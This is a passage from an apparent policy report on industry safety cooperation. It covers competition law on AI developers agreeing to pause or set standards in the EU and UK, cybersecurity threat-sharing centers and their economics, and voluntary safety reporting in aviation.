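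Later events partly support the ACM. Supermarkets improved their chicken separately, and in 2020 the ACM found that it exceeded the standards of the abandoned agreement. Animal welfare groups had campaigned for this, and labels let shoppers recognize better chicken. AI companies could compete on safety in a similar way if customers could compare test results, but most customers cannot yet.

### The British rules

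The UK equivalent of Article 101(1) is the Chapter I prohibition in the Competition Act 1998, which the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) enforces. The act contains the same four conditions for exemption as EU law. As Hua and Belfield explain, British courts no longer have to interpret the prohibition consistently with new EU case law, so UK and EU law may diverge.

The CMA's guidance on green agreements, published in October 2023, introduced one difference from EU law. For most environmental agreements, the CMA still compares the harm and benefit to consumers of the products concerned. For agreements that fight climate change, it counts the benefits to all UK consumers, because it considers climate change an exceptional threat. Under that rule, the imaginary pause would pass the test on consumers' share, because the benefit of €1 billion would count in full against the loss of €450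 million.

The CMA has not extended its rule for climate agreements to AI. Developers could argue that a catastrophe affecting millions of people is as exceptional as climate change. But the benefits of a climate agreement must be in line with binding requirements or established national or international targets, and no comparable target exists for the risk from AI. The guidance also does not cover broader social aims such as animal welfare, so the CMA would probably want the government to decide on any extension.

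Under British law, executives who agree with competitors to limit production or supply can also go to prison for up to five years. They commit no offense if the arrangement provides for publishing the relevant details in an official gazette before it takes effect, so if a pause were announced this way, the legal risk would fall mainly on the companies. Consumers can also bring class actions. In *Merricks v Mastercard*, a £14 billion claim on behalf of 46 million people settled for £200 million.

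### Asking for comfort in Brussels and London

Until 2004, companies could notify the Commission of an agreement and ask for an individual exemption. Now they must judge for themselves whether their agreements meet the four conditions. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* that the Commission therefore cannot grant the kind of waiver Amodei wanted from the US government. This is broadly right, but developers have other options.

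Developers can ask the European Commission for informal guidance on a new or unresolved question. The Commission introduced this procedure in 2004 and first formally used it for two groups of competitors working on sustainability and industrial policy goals, according to Freshfields' *European Commission gives informal guidance*. Both projects were open and voluntary and involved negotiating or buying together. A shared test open to any developer would resemble them more closely than a pause would. The Commission can also declare on its own initiative that an agreement does not breach Article 101 if the EU's public interest requires it, though it has never used this power. It has been revising the regulation that contains the power, so developers can ask for a clearer procedure.

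The 2023 guidelines contain what Constantin calls a soft safe harbor for competitors' sustainability standards. To qualify, a standard must be open to all competitors and must not bind those that stay out, and members must remain free to exceed it. Members may exchange only the sensitive information they need and must give others access to the result on equal terms. The standard must also either avoid significantly raising prices or reducing quality, or cover members whose combined market share is 20 percent or less. The Commission defines sustainability broadly enough to include human rights and resilient infrastructure, so a standard against AI attacks on hospitals might fit. The guidelines' general chapter on standards offers similar assurance for open, transparent and voluntary processes, whether or not they concern sustainability. The standards authority that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic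 are planning could meet those terms if it gave smaller developers a real say.

In Britain, the CMA invites companies to discuss green agreements with it before they start. It does not expect to fine companies that disclosed the relevant facts and dealt with its concerns. On other subjects, it can give a short opinion if a question is new and of general interest. Ministers can go further and exclude an agreement from the Chapter I prohibition by order if there are "exceptional and compelling reasons of public policy". They did this in March 2020 to let supermarkets coordinate food supplies during the pandemic. Such an order could protect an AI pause from British competition law, but not from EU or US law.

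### Recent statements by the authorities

Neither authority appears to have published guidance on safety cooperation between AI developers. Teresa Ribera, the Commission's executive vice-president for competition, spoke about AI in New York on September 17, 2026, five days after Amodei's essay. She said a key focus of enforcement was stopping large technology companies from extending their past dominance into AI. Law360 reported that month that she saw competition in AI as a way to reduce risk and had also raised the need to regulate AI companies. If so, she would probably prefer a legal duty to a pause agreed between companies. EU law already requires some AI developers to report serious incidents, and they can comply without making an agreement with rivals.

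The CMA joined the Commission and the American agencies in a 2024 statement of principles on competition in AI, which it presented as support for fair and open markets. The CMA's *AI and collusion* (2026) concerns how algorithms and AI affect prices and choice. In February 2026 the British business secretary, Kyle (2026), announced an agreement between the UK and the EU to strengthen cooperation between their competition authorities. Developers that seek guidance from the CMA should therefore describe their project in terms they would be equally willing to defend before the Commission.

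## Information sharing and analysis centers

In the United States, private companies own most of the banks, telephone networks and power plants, so federal agencies cannot see many of the attacks on them. *Presidential Decision Directive/NSC-63*, which President Bill Clinton signed on May 22, 1998, was meant to address this. It called for an information sharing and analysis center (ISAC). NSTAC, a committee that advises the president on telecommunications, describes this as a private body that would gather and analyze reports of threats and intrusions, "sanitize" them and pass them on to industry. The ISAC would also pass information to a new threat center at the FBI, according to a summary by the Justice Department's Office of Justice Programs.

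The directive did not require any company to join, and industries soon set up separate centers. The financial sector founded the first, FS-ISAC, in 1999. An existing coordination center became the center for telecommunications in early 2000, and 19 technology companies announced one for their industry in January 2001. That June, according to the Congressional Research Service (2001), one of the plan's open questions was still whether the private sector was able and willing to share information with the government.

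### One warning from report to response

Suppose an employee at bank A opens an email attachment that looks like an invoice but installs a hidden program. The bank's security team finds that the program is contacting an unfamiliar server. The team sends the bank's ISAC the sender's address, the server's network address and a hash of the file. It leaves out the employee's name and any information about customers.

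An analyst at the center checks whether other members have seen the same attack, then removes the bank's name and any other identifying details, such as the name of an internal computer. The sender chooses the warning's label from the Traffic Light Protocol, a widely used set of rules on how far recipients may pass information along.

| Label | Who may see the information |
|---|---|
| Red | Only the individuals who receive it directly |
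| Amber+Strict | People in the recipient's organization who need it |
| Amber | The same people, and clients of the organization who need it |
| Green | The wider security community, but not the public |
| Clear | Anyone |

If a bank marks information Amber under the Traffic Light Protocol, a member that runs computer systems for small banks may warn those banks, but nobody may post the details online. The protocol is a convention and not a law, so a center has to enforce it through its membership agreement and, as a last resort, by expelling members that leak.

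Bank B blocks the server, searches its own records and finds that one of its computers contacted the same address two days earlier. It reports this to the center along with a second server address that bank A had missed, so bank A gets something useful in return for its warning. If bank B had instead found that the address belonged to a harmless service, reporting that would have kept other members from blocking the service by mistake.

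Removing the sender's name from a report helps only if the center can keep its own files secret. In January 2003 the software company NGSS cut ties with CERT, a government-sponsored center that collected reports of security flaws. NGSS claimed that CERT had passed its information to third parties, including potential competitors. Around the same time, a hacker intercepted CERT documents about a serious flaw in a Sun Microsystems product and posted the details to a public mailing list. *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (Gal-Or and Ghose, 2005) cites both incidents to show why companies worry about leaks.

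### Members, fees and the government's part

FS-ISAC, the financial industry's center, is a nonprofit that its members govern and fund, with larger firms paying higher fees. Centers vet applicants because an attacker who joined could learn what the defenders know. The electricity industry's center belongs to the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which also enforces reliability rules. The corporation keeps the center's staff separate from its enforcement staff so that utilities can report weaknesses to the center without revealing them to the people who could penalize them.

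The government supplies intelligence, some money and legal protection, including the antitrust exemption in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* that a temporary extension keeps the act's protections in place until December 11, 2026, and that banks and utilities want Congress to extend them through 2035.

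Classified intelligence has proved less useful to companies than one might expect. The Department of Homeland Security granted 396 security clearances to people in the private sector in 2024, up from 256 in 2023. But its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) gave companies no classified threat indicators that year because it had concluded that their likely successes did not justify the cost of technology and staff, according to the Intelligence Community Office of the Inspector General's *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2025). The Treasury instead turns intelligence about threats to finance into unclassified notices. In May 2024 it also launched an automated feed tailored to financial institutions.

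### Joining a center and using it

Membership figures are a poor guide to how much members share. InfraGard, an FBI-led network with a similar purpose, grew from 277 members in October 2000 to more than 6,700 by February 2003. But *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn, 2003) cites a 2002 survey in which fewer than 10 percent of respondents said their company told an ISAC after a security incident, and about 48 percent said it told nobody. The survey presumably included firms that belonged to no ISAC, so it understates how often members reported, but joining had still clearly outpaced reporting.

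A government review of the early centers for information technology, telecommunications, energy, water and electricity found that some had made more progress than others on the activities suggested in the 1998 directive, as Gal-Or and Ghose note.

The center with the largest membership, the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC), served about 17,000 state, local, tribal and territorial government organizations in early 2025, according to the National Law Review's *MS-ISAC Loses Funding and Cooperative Agreement with CIS* (2025). It sent its members warnings and also helped them respond to attacks. A town with no security staff has good reason to call such a center after an attack, and the center learns about the attack by helping.

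Another way to get incident information is to collect it automatically. In an Energy Department program, devices at the edge of participants' networks collect signs of attack, which the program then shares with industry. A company decides once whether to take part, so its lawyers do not have to reconsider sharing after every incident. This works for suspicious network traffic, but the devices cannot record, for example, why an engineer ignored an alarm.

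### Automated Indicator Sharing

The government's own attempt at fast, automatic exchange, CISA's Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS) system, has a much better documented record, and it is poor. Since 2016, AIS has let companies, agencies, ISACs and foreign partners trade threat indicators in a machine-readable format. Participation is free and voluntary. The system hides each source's identity unless the source agrees to be named, and it sends possible personal data to a human reviewer.

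The DHS Office of Inspector General's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025) gives these figures. The indicator counts include defensive measures, such as ways to block a threat.

| Year | Federal participants | Other participants | Indicators shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 33 | 155 | 1.7 million |
| 2018 | 33 | 219 | 4.4 million |
| 2019 | 45 | 223 | 4.6 million |
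| 2020 | 52 | 252 | 12.0 million |
| 2021 | 21 | 129 | 9.9 million |
| 2022 | 18 | 117 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 17 | 71 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 18 | 87 | 10.3 million |

Participation fell by 65 percent between 2020 and 2024, from 304 organizations to 105. This decline looks like a failure, even though the number of direct participants understates the system's reach, since one ISAC can pass indicators to thousands of members. At an average operating cost of $1 million a month, the system cost about $114,000 per participant in 2024.

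One participant accounts for nearly all of the apparent recovery in the volume of indicators in 2024. This cybersecurity platform, which joined in March of that year, supplied 89 percent of the indicators in the collection open to everyone and 83 percent of those in the federal collection. Without it, the total would have been about 1.5 million. The collections probably overlap, so the totals may count many indicators twice.

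The 2022 collapse also had one main cause. FedScoop's *CISA’s outreach issues hinder threat-sharing service, watchdog says* reports that a federal agency that had supplied about 9 million indicators stopped sharing them, citing "unspecified security concerns" about transferring information from its own system. Two contributors can change the system's total by millions, so it does not have much of a sharing community.

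The inspector general largely blames poor outreach. CISA stopped promoting AIS in May 2022 without explanation, and at least one major organization learned of the system only through its own research. Better promotion would surely have helped, but it cannot be the whole answer, because about half the participants had already left by the end of 2021, before the pause began.

Poor quality is a more likely reason for members to lose interest. In 2019 and 2020, when participation was at its height, the information was "not always adequate to identify and mitigate cyber threats", according to the review quoted in Inside Cybersecurity's *DHS Inspector General cites unresolved problems in info-sharing system*. CISA officials later said that users minded the volume less than the difficulty of finding what mattered to their own industry. A hospital and a power company need different warnings, and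 some security equipment can hold only a limited list of addresses to block. AIS had no sector-specific collections, which are one of the main things an ISAC provides. CISA has since added a score that helps users filter indicators.

Participating in AIS was harder because many commercial security products did not properly support its formats. An organization could receive an indicator but be unable to load it into its own defenses. Federal agencies also told CISA that they lacked the staff to prepare information for outsiders, or had nothing new to offer.

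The participants who spoke to the inspector general's staff found AIS useful, but only 10 of the 135 approached gave feedback, and none of the 10 was a federal agency. Participants who had lost interest in the system were probably the least likely to respond.

Most of the participants left even though the 2015 act's antitrust exemption and its protection from other lawsuits were in force throughout the decline. This suggests that legal protection does not give firms a reason to contribute, though some may still need it.

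### The end of federal money for MS-ISAC

MS-ISAC had a different problem. Its members liked it but had never had to pay for it. For 21 years the Department of Homeland Security subsidized its services through an agreement with the Center for Internet Security, the nonprofit that runs it, according to Cybersecurity Dive. In March 2025 the Trump administration announced a $10 million cut. The nonprofit paid for the affected services itself until September 30, when the remaining federal support also ended, according to its *MS-ISAC® Membership FAQ*. MS-ISAC then moved to paid membership.

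CISA called this the "planned end" of the agreement and said it would support local governments with grants, free tools and expertise. These can replace some of what a town loses, but not a place where towns warn one another, unless the towns use the grants to pay for MS-ISAC membership. Help Net Security's *CISA says it will fill the gap* reported that the cut left MS-ISAC's core services intact but reduced some important support.

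Spread evenly over 17,000 organizations, $10 million is about $590 each. A large state can easily afford that, but a village with one part-time computer technician may decide it can't. If the village leaves, the other members would lose some early warnings, because attackers often try a method on weak targets before using it elsewhere. The village has no reason to count the benefit to others when deciding whether to pay. *Beyond Federal Funding* (Center for Internet Security, December 2025) presented the loss of federal funding as an opportunity. That is unsurprising, since the Center was trying to sell memberships.

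### Why a firm might let others do the sharing

Economists call it free riding when someone enjoys a shared benefit without contributing to it. Gordon and colleagues built a model of this for two firms in a security-sharing group. Each firm chooses how much to spend on security, *x*, and passes on a share θ of what it learns, where θ lies between 0 and 1. Its probability of a breach, *P*, falls as it spends more, and also as it receives more from the other firm. If a breach would cost it *L*, it chooses *x* to minimize

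*P* × *L* + *x*

In the simplest version, knowledge worth a dollar that arrives from the other firm protects just as well as a dollar of the firm's own spending. Suppose each firm would spend $10 million if it were on its own, and an enforceable agreement makes both share half of what they learn. Each then needs to spend only

*x* = 10 − 0.5 × *x*, so *x* ≈ $6.7 million

Both firms are as well protected as before and save a third of the cost. In other versions of the model, sharing can raise or lower a firm's security, but enforced sharing always reduces the firm's total expected costs.

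Each firm now decides for itself whether to share half its information or none. The table shows what a firm spends, in millions of dollars, using the same numbers. Its protection is the same in all four cases.

| | Other firm shares half | Other firm shares nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Firm shares half | 6.7 | 10 |
| Firm shares nothing | 5 | 10 |

If the other firm shares, withholding saves $1.7 million, because the other firm gets no help and has to spend the full $10 million itself, and half of what it learns then goes to the firm that withheld. If the other firm shares nothing, a firm gains nothing by sharing. Gordon and colleagues conclude that, without some further incentive, neither firm will share.

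They show that a group could fix this by charging each member for the others' losses from breaches, minus the losses expected if everyone cooperated fully. Each member would then care about the others' security as much as its own. But the group would need to know what every breach cost and how likely each firm was to suffer one, and firms that hide their breaches are unlikely to supply those figures.

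The model leaves out some things that make sharing easier. Members of a real center deal with one another for years, and a firm that never contributes may find that others stop answering its questions. A single warning also takes little effort to send, and receiving one suspicious address from a rival does not lead a bank to cut its security budget. The prediction that firms will share nothing fits deep technical knowledge, such as a method that took a team a year to develop, better than everyday warnings.

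The model also assumes that a firm neither gains nor loses when the other suffers a breach. This is doubtful between competitors. If a hacked bank's customers would move to its rival, the rival has one more reason to withhold information.

### When competition encourages sharing

Gal-Or and Ghose made competition the center of their model and reached a more hopeful result. Two firms sell similar products. They first choose how much to invest in security and how much to share, and then they set their prices. Each firm's sales are

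*a* − *b* × (its own price) + *c* × (its rival's price) + *B*

Here *c* measures how closely the products substitute for each other, and *B* is the effect of security on demand. A firm's *B* rises when the firm invests in security, because customers trust it more. *B* also rises when the rival shares information, because customers know the firm can learn from that information. *B* falls when the firm's own reports leak and frighten customers away.

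It may seem that a firm would never help its rival win customers. But a rival with stronger demand raises its price, which makes it easier for the firm to charge more too. If both firms share the same amount, each ends up charging

(*a* + *B*) ÷ (2*b* − *c*)

If *b* is 2 and sharing raises *B* by 6 for both firms, each can charge 2 more when *c* is 1, and about 2.7 more when the products are closer substitutes and *c* is 1.8. The model therefore predicts more sharing where competition is stronger. It also predicts more sharing among larger firms, which spread the benefit over more sales. One firm's sharing encourages the other's, so a firm that commits early can lead its rival to share more. In the model, neither firm shares everything, because the risk of leaks eventually becomes too great.

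These results depend on customers valuing the cooperation. If a rival's sharing does not raise demand for the firm's product, the model predicts no sharing. The predictions can also reverse when security costs grow with sales, as when a firm pays an outside security company a fee based on the firm's size. Sharing knowledge then lowers the rival's cost for each extra sale, and the rival may cut its price in response.

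In Gal-Or and Ghose's model, firms share information partly because sharing softens price competition. They still find that sharing makes society better off, and more so if the firms coordinate how much they share, provided the members do not use the group to agree on prices. They recommend legislation that allows this coordination but forbids price collusion.

The record supports neither model completely. Firms share some information, which is more than Gordon and colleagues predict without incentives, but AIS depends on a few contributors, which looks a lot like free riding. Finance, where firms sell similar services and set up the first center, fits Gal-Or and Ghose's model. But banks also have money, strict regulators and large debts to one another, any of which could explain their interest. Competition cannot explain why federal agencies left AIS, since they do not compete for customers.

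### Reporting an attacker and reporting a mistake

A bank that warns others about a break-in might report that an attacker is sending a certain file from a certain address. It might also report that it had left an administrator's account poorly protected for eight months and took five weeks to notice the intruder. Other banks could learn more from the second disclosure, but the bank has many more reasons to withhold it.

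In the first report, the bank is a victim and the attacker has the most to lose. The second could help a customer prove negligence in court, prompt a regulator to investigate, or drive customers away. Research cited by Gordon and colleagues found that some announced breaches measurably reduced a company's market value, and Gal-Or and Ghose cite a 2002 report in which technology executives worried more about losing consumer confidence than about the direct financial damage.

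Sharing information about attacks also benefits the sender more than sharing accounts of its own poor decisions. An attacker who has targeted one bank will probably try others, so a bank can expect a rival's discovery to help it within days. An account of a bank's own poor decisions mostly helps others avoid them, because the bank has already learned from them.

Federal bodies have no customers to lose, yet CISA officials told the DHS Office of Inspector General that these bodies tend to be reluctant to send data about their own incidents through automated connections. Part of the reason may be embarrassment or fear of Congress's reaction.

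Reports of mistakes are also harder to anonymize. A network address is just as useful without the name of the bank that found it, but an account of how a bank misjudged an alarm needs details about its systems, staff and timing, which may identify the bank in a small industry. The AI center that the White House proposed in 2025 would often face this problem, because many of the most useful reports would concern a developer's own model.

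## Voluntary safety reporting in aviation

Pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics have sent NASA accounts of their own mistakes for fifty years, even though they could lose their licenses if the regulator saw those accounts. The system was created after an airline crash. Six weeks before that crash, pilots at another airline had narrowly avoided a similar one.

### A warning that stayed inside United

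On December 1, 1974, TWA flight 514 was flying from Indianapolis to Washington when crosswinds forced it to divert to Dulles Airport. A controller cleared the crew for the approach, but the pilots misunderstood the clearance and descended too early to 1,800 feet, the minimum altitude for a later part of the approach. The plane hit a ridge about 25 nautical miles west of the airport, killing all 92 people on board.

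That October, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake at the same place, at night, and narrowly missed the mountain. After landing, they realized what had happened and told their company's new internal reporting program, which warned all United pilots. NASA's *ASRS* says there was no way at the time to pass the warning to other airlines. Linda Connell, who later ran NASA's reporting system, puts more of the blame on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). In *Safety through confidentiality*, published by the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA), she recalls that United had also told the FAA, which replied that it "didn't know what to do with the information". Neither account suggests that United was trying to keep an advantage over TWA.

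### Why pilots would not write to the regulator

The FAA can fine pilots and suspend the certificates they need to fly. In 1975 it opened its own reporting program and received no reports for six months, according to AOPA. Pilots feared punishment, and they also had an old grievance. According to *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Eisenbraun, 1980), aviation groups that had helped the FAA study near midair collisions in the 1960s and early 1970s came to believe that it had manipulated their data or left them out.

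The Air Line Pilots Association, a union, told the FAA that the agency could not receive the reports itself. The FAA therefore turned to NASA, which studied human error in flight but had no power to punish anyone. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened on April 15, 1976. NASA runs it, and the FAA pays most of the cost. Unions and pilots' groups agreed to recommend ASRS to their members after the FAA agreed to keep the names of airlines and the makes of aircraft out of the database. These groups also got seats on a committee that advises NASA.

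The designers had expected about 2,000 reports a year. In the first quarter, NASA received 1,464 and sent 130 alerts, according to *NASA aviation safety reporting system*. Connell says the FAA's deputy administrator had also insisted on a strong promise of immunity, so the change of recipient may not fully explain the high number of reports.

### One report from the cockpit to an alert

A pilot landing at Los Angeles in heavy rain might nearly turn onto closed pavement because the painted X marking it as closed is hard to see. That evening, the pilot could spend half an hour reporting the incident on NASA's online form. The top of the form, called the identification strip, has fields for a name and contact details, and the rest is for describing what happened.

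NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes how staff handle a report:

1. They stamp it with the date and time it arrived.
2. Two analysts read it within five working days. Many of the analysts are experienced pilots, controllers or mechanics.
3. If it describes a hazard that somebody should fix, NASA can send an alert, without identifying details, to an organization with the authority to do so.
4. Analysts group reports about the same event and choose some for fuller study. They may phone the pilot with questions.
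5. They remove everything that could identify the pilot and return the strip as proof of filing, without keeping a copy.
6. The finished record goes into a public database, where the airport usually appears as "ZZZ", and NASA destroys the original.

The analysts need the pilot's name briefly so they can ask why something happened, which they could not do with an anonymous letter. In 1979, about 16 percent of reports needed a follow-up call, and analysts reached about 70 percent of those reporters. The FAA says NASA has never breached a reporter's confidentiality.

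In 2023, NASA alerted the Los Angeles airport to a problem with its taxiway markings. The airport replied that the area met standards but it would repaint and enlarge the X and move it closer to the runway. NASA could not have ordered these changes. It also could not order a solar power plant in the California desert to move the mirrors that were dazzling pilots, but its alert helped bring the problem to the state energy commission's attention, and the operator eventually repositioned the mirrors.

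Most reports do not lead to an alert. By April 2026, NASA had received over 2.3 million reports and issued more than 8,150 alerts, or roughly one for every 280 reports, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). AOPA said in 2018 that about 7 percent of reports reach the public database.

### What the waiver forgives

The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) describes two protections for pilots who report to NASA. First, the FAA promises not to ask NASA for the report and not to use it, or anything derived from it, to punish anyone. Reports of crimes and accidents are exceptions, and NASA passes them on with the sender's name attached. Reports of crimes go to the Justice Department and the FAA, and reports of accidents go to the FAA and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates crashes.

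The second protection, the waiver of penalties, matters when the FAA learns of a violation in some other way, such as from a controller who saw it on radar. The FAA may still find that the pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's certificate if all of these are true:

- The violation was inadvertent and not deliberate.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident, or conduct showing that the pilot lacks qualification or competency.
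- The FAA has not found the pilot guilty of a violation in an enforcement action during the five years before the event.
- The pilot can prove that he or she sent NASA a written report within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when he or she knew or should have known about it.

If the FAA finds a violation each time, the waiver can spare a pilot a penalty only once in five years. Pilots can keep reporting after that, and the FAA still cannot use their reports against them. The waiver doesn't apply to air traffic controllers covered by their own program, and it doesn't stop employers from disciplining their employees.

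The original waiver was much more generous, because one report protected everyone involved in an event. FAA head Langhorne Bond tried to abolish it in 1979. He said that over two years it had blocked 116 actions against airline pilots, while the FAA completed 324. He also complained that one airline had given its pilots blank forms and told them to file whenever they might have broken a rule.

The system's defenders replied that the waiver rarely stopped the FAA from acting. In a sample of about 3,300 cases from 1978 in which the FAA had asked whether a report existed, NASA found only 175 matches. Congressman John Burton calculated that about 28 percent of the blocked cases had failed because the FAA had not asked NASA within the 45 days allowed. Both the defenders' figure and Bond's could be right, because the defenders' covers all the FAA's queries and Bond's covers only cases against airline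 pilots.

Bond settled for a narrower waiver that protects only the person who files a report, and that person must prove they filed it. Pilots kept submitting reports, and the annual total rose from about 3,000 in the early days to 32,000 by 1997, according to *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System* (1997). This increase suggests that blanket immunity was not essential.

### Where the reports come from

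The system has grown enormously since then.

| Year | Reports to NASA, in thousands |
|---|---|
| 2014 | 90.1 |
| 2017 | 94.3 |
| 2019 | 107.9 |
| 2020 | 65.7 |
| 2021 | 85.5 |
| 2022 | 95.5 |
| 2023 | 106.1 |
| 2025 | About 126 (estimate) |

The 2025 estimate comes from NASA's *Supporting Statement*, a filing based on reports received up to September 1 of that year. According to the filing, about 107,100 of the 126,000 reports, or 85 percent, come from airlines, which forward them from their own programs. The total therefore depends heavily on how many airlines have connected their systems to NASA's, and is a poor measure of how willing people are to write to NASA directly.

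Processing the reports costs about $3 million a year, or $24 each. The government's automated exchange for cyber threats, described in the previous section, cost about four times as much to run and attracted few contributors. NASA now also runs a similar system for railroads, and hospitals have tried to copy the model.

### Programs inside the airlines

Airlines have their own reporting programs, through which they can retrain a pilot or rewrite a checklist, which NASA cannot do. The best known is the Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP), which American Airlines pioneered in the 1990s. It is based on a written agreement between the airline, the FAA and usually a union.

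A pilot who has flown at the wrong altitude files a report with the airline. A review committee, with one member each from the company, the union and the FAA, then decides whether the program covers it. The members try to reach a consensus, and the FAA's member decides if they cannot. The committee rejects reports involving crime, drugs, alcohol, deliberate falsification or intentional disregard for safety. If it accepts the report, the FAA does not penalize the pilot, though the committee may ask for extra training.

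The committee knows the airline's routes and procedures, so it can often find a better remedy than an outsider could. But NASA points out that a company may be tempted to suppress reports that make it look bad, and that its staff may not be fully candid about themselves and one another. A lesson learned at one airline can also fail to reach the others, as happened with United's in 1974. Most ASAP programs therefore share their reports with NASA.

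**Flight data monitoring.** Under Flight Operational Quality Assurance (FOQA), airlines analyze data that their planes record on ordinary flights. Software might flag every landing in which the plane was too fast at 500 feet, even if the pilots noticed nothing wrong. The airline's gatekeeper, typically a pilot whom the union trusts, can contact the crew to learn the reason without telling managers who they were. The FAA sees combined data and may not use them against the airline or its crews unless an act was criminal or deliberate.

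An airline can also report its own violations to the FAA, which is called voluntary disclosure. If a maintenance department discovers it missed an inspection, for example, the airline can avoid a fine by meeting five conditions. It must tell the FAA promptly, before the agency finds out by other means. The violation must have been inadvertent and must not cast doubt on the airline's qualifications. The airline must stop the violation immediately and agree on a lasting fix. The FAA then sends a letter of correction and closes the case, unless the airline fails to complete the fix.

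An airline's disclosure doesn't reliably protect its staff. AviationPros' *A Twist on Advisory Circular 00-58* describes a company that disclosed that one of its pilots had failed to log a problem with the landing gear. The FAA took no action against the company or its mechanics but suspended the pilot, who had not filed a report with NASA, for 60 days. The NTSB, which hears pilots' appeals, upheld the suspension. In *Moshea v. NTSB* (2009), a federal appeals court sent the case back because the board had not properly considered the company's disclosure as a defense.

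Since 2007, the Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing program (ASIAS) has combined ASAP reports and flight data from many airlines with the FAA's own records. MITRE, a nonprofit research organization, holds the airlines' data. An airline can compare its rate of unstable landing approaches with the rate for all members, but it can't look up a particular competitor's rate. This arrangement carries little antitrust risk because the data cover flight operations rather than future ticket prices.

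| Program | Who can identify the people involved | What others receive |
|---|---|---|
| ASRS | NASA's analysts, for a short time | Alerts and a public database without names |
| ASAP | The airline's program staff and review committee | Reports without names, for NASA and ASIAS |
| FOQA | The gatekeeper | Combined data for the FAA, and flight data without crew names for ASIAS |
| Voluntary disclosure | The airline and the FAA | Very little |
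| ASIAS | Nobody, in normal use | Pooled results for members and the FAA |

### Secrecy laws and court orders

A law Congress passed in 1996 lets the FAA withhold from the public safety information that companies or individuals provide voluntarily, if releasing it would discourage them from providing more. A 2012 law exempts ASAP reports, FOQA data and similar material from public records requests to the FAA. Neither law clearly stops a judge from ordering an airline to give its copies of this material to someone who is suing it.

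Courts have disagreed about whether to recognize a privilege for voluntary safety reports. After an American Airlines jet hit a mountain near Cali, Colombia, in 1995, the victims' families sought material from ASAP, the airline's voluntary reporting program. In 1997 a federal judge in Florida recognized a limited privilege for that material, partly because pilots might stop reporting if plaintiffs could read what they wrote.

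In 2006 a Comair jet tried to take off from the wrong runway in Lexington, Kentucky, and crashed, killing 49 people. Victims' families asked for Comair's ASAP reports, which might have shown whether the airline knew of similar mistakes. In 2008 a federal court in Kentucky ordered the airline to hand them over. The court reasoned that Congress had restricted what the FAA could publish but had not created a privilege against disclosure in lawsuits.

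The Kentucky ruling exposed a serious gap in the protection of reports, because a pilot deciding whether to file one cannot know which judge will later rule on a request for it. The families also had a serious interest in seeing the reports, because an airline that had read several warnings and done nothing would deserve to lose. Courts can reduce the conflict by having names removed and forbidding the parties to publish the reports. NASA avoids most of it by destroying the originals, so a court cannot order it to produce them.

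### Pilots and airlines abandon the action programs

In October 2008, American's ASAP shut down after 14 years. The Allied Pilots Association, which represents American's pilots, accused the airline of using the program to discipline captains for inadvertent mistakes. The union wanted stronger protection written into the agreement and said it would not accept "any process that labels our pilots as reckless", as NBC DFW reported. Programs for pilots at Delta and its subsidiary Comair also lapsed. Pilots at US Airways dropped out soon after American's pilots did, according to eTurboNews.

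It is unclear from the public accounts how often American punished pilots for what they had reported. The airline and its pilots' union were also fighting about much else. They were in contract talks, and the union was opposing the airline's request for antitrust immunity for an alliance with transatlantic partners. ISHN reported that the two sides had extended the program in April while they argued over protections. In *Foundation Regrets American Airlines’ Safety Program Demise* (2008), the Flight Safety Foundation, an independent nonprofit, blamed both sides for letting the program end.

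When an ASAP agreement needs periodic renewal, either side can withhold renewal as leverage in a pay dispute. The union also complained of a risk that the FAA's promises could not remove, because a pilot may fear the airline's chief pilot more than the regulator. American's pilots could still report to NASA and qualify for the waiver, but the airline's review committee received no new reports until the program resumed.

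### Southwest's missed inspections

The Southwest case shows what can happen when the regulator is too accommodating. In March 2007, Southwest Airlines disclosed that it had flown 46 Boeing 737s without required inspections for fuselage cracks. It should have grounded the planes until it had inspected them, but it kept flying them for several more days, on more than 1,400 flights, after telling the FAA that the violation had stopped. Inspectors later found cracks in some of the planes.

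The FAA supervisor overseeing Southwest's maintenance accepted the disclosure despite knowing that the planes were still flying. Acceptance would normally have closed the case without a fine. Two FAA inspectors, Charalambe Boutris and Douglas Peters, objected and eventually took the matter to Congress, which held a hearing in April 2008. The ASRS was not an alternative to going to Congress, since NASA (2021) states that it is neither a whistleblowing nor an enforcement system.

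The FAA proposed a $10.2 million fine in March 2008, a year after the disclosure, and Southwest settled for $7.5 million in 2009. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA office had grown too close to the airline and had repeatedly accepted disclosures about missed safety orders without making sure that Southwest had fixed the underlying problem.

The disclosure policy already required Southwest to stop the violation and fix its cause. Nobody with authority checked that it had, and the inspectors who wanted to check had to go around their own supervisor. The inspector general recommended that a second, more senior official review each disclosure before the FAA accepts it. The extra review adds a little delay but does not harm an airline that discloses honestly.

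### Close calls over the Potomac

On the evening of January 29, 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter collided with a PSA Airlines jet about to land at Reagan National Airport, near Washington. All 67 people on the two aircraft died. The helicopter was following Route 4, a published route that passes close to the landing path for one of the runways.

Several databases already contained signs of the danger, which Price (2026) summarized for the NTSB in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*.

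| Source | Airplanes and helicopters near the airport |
|---|---|
| Reports by pilots, controllers and others | More than 18 reports of close calls a year |
| Collision-avoidance commands in cockpits | 15 a month |
| Tracking system ARIA | 390 encounters a month within one nautical mile sideways and 400 feet vertically |
| Tracking system PDARS | 65.6 encounters a month within 1,000 feet, of which 5.6 were within 500 feet |

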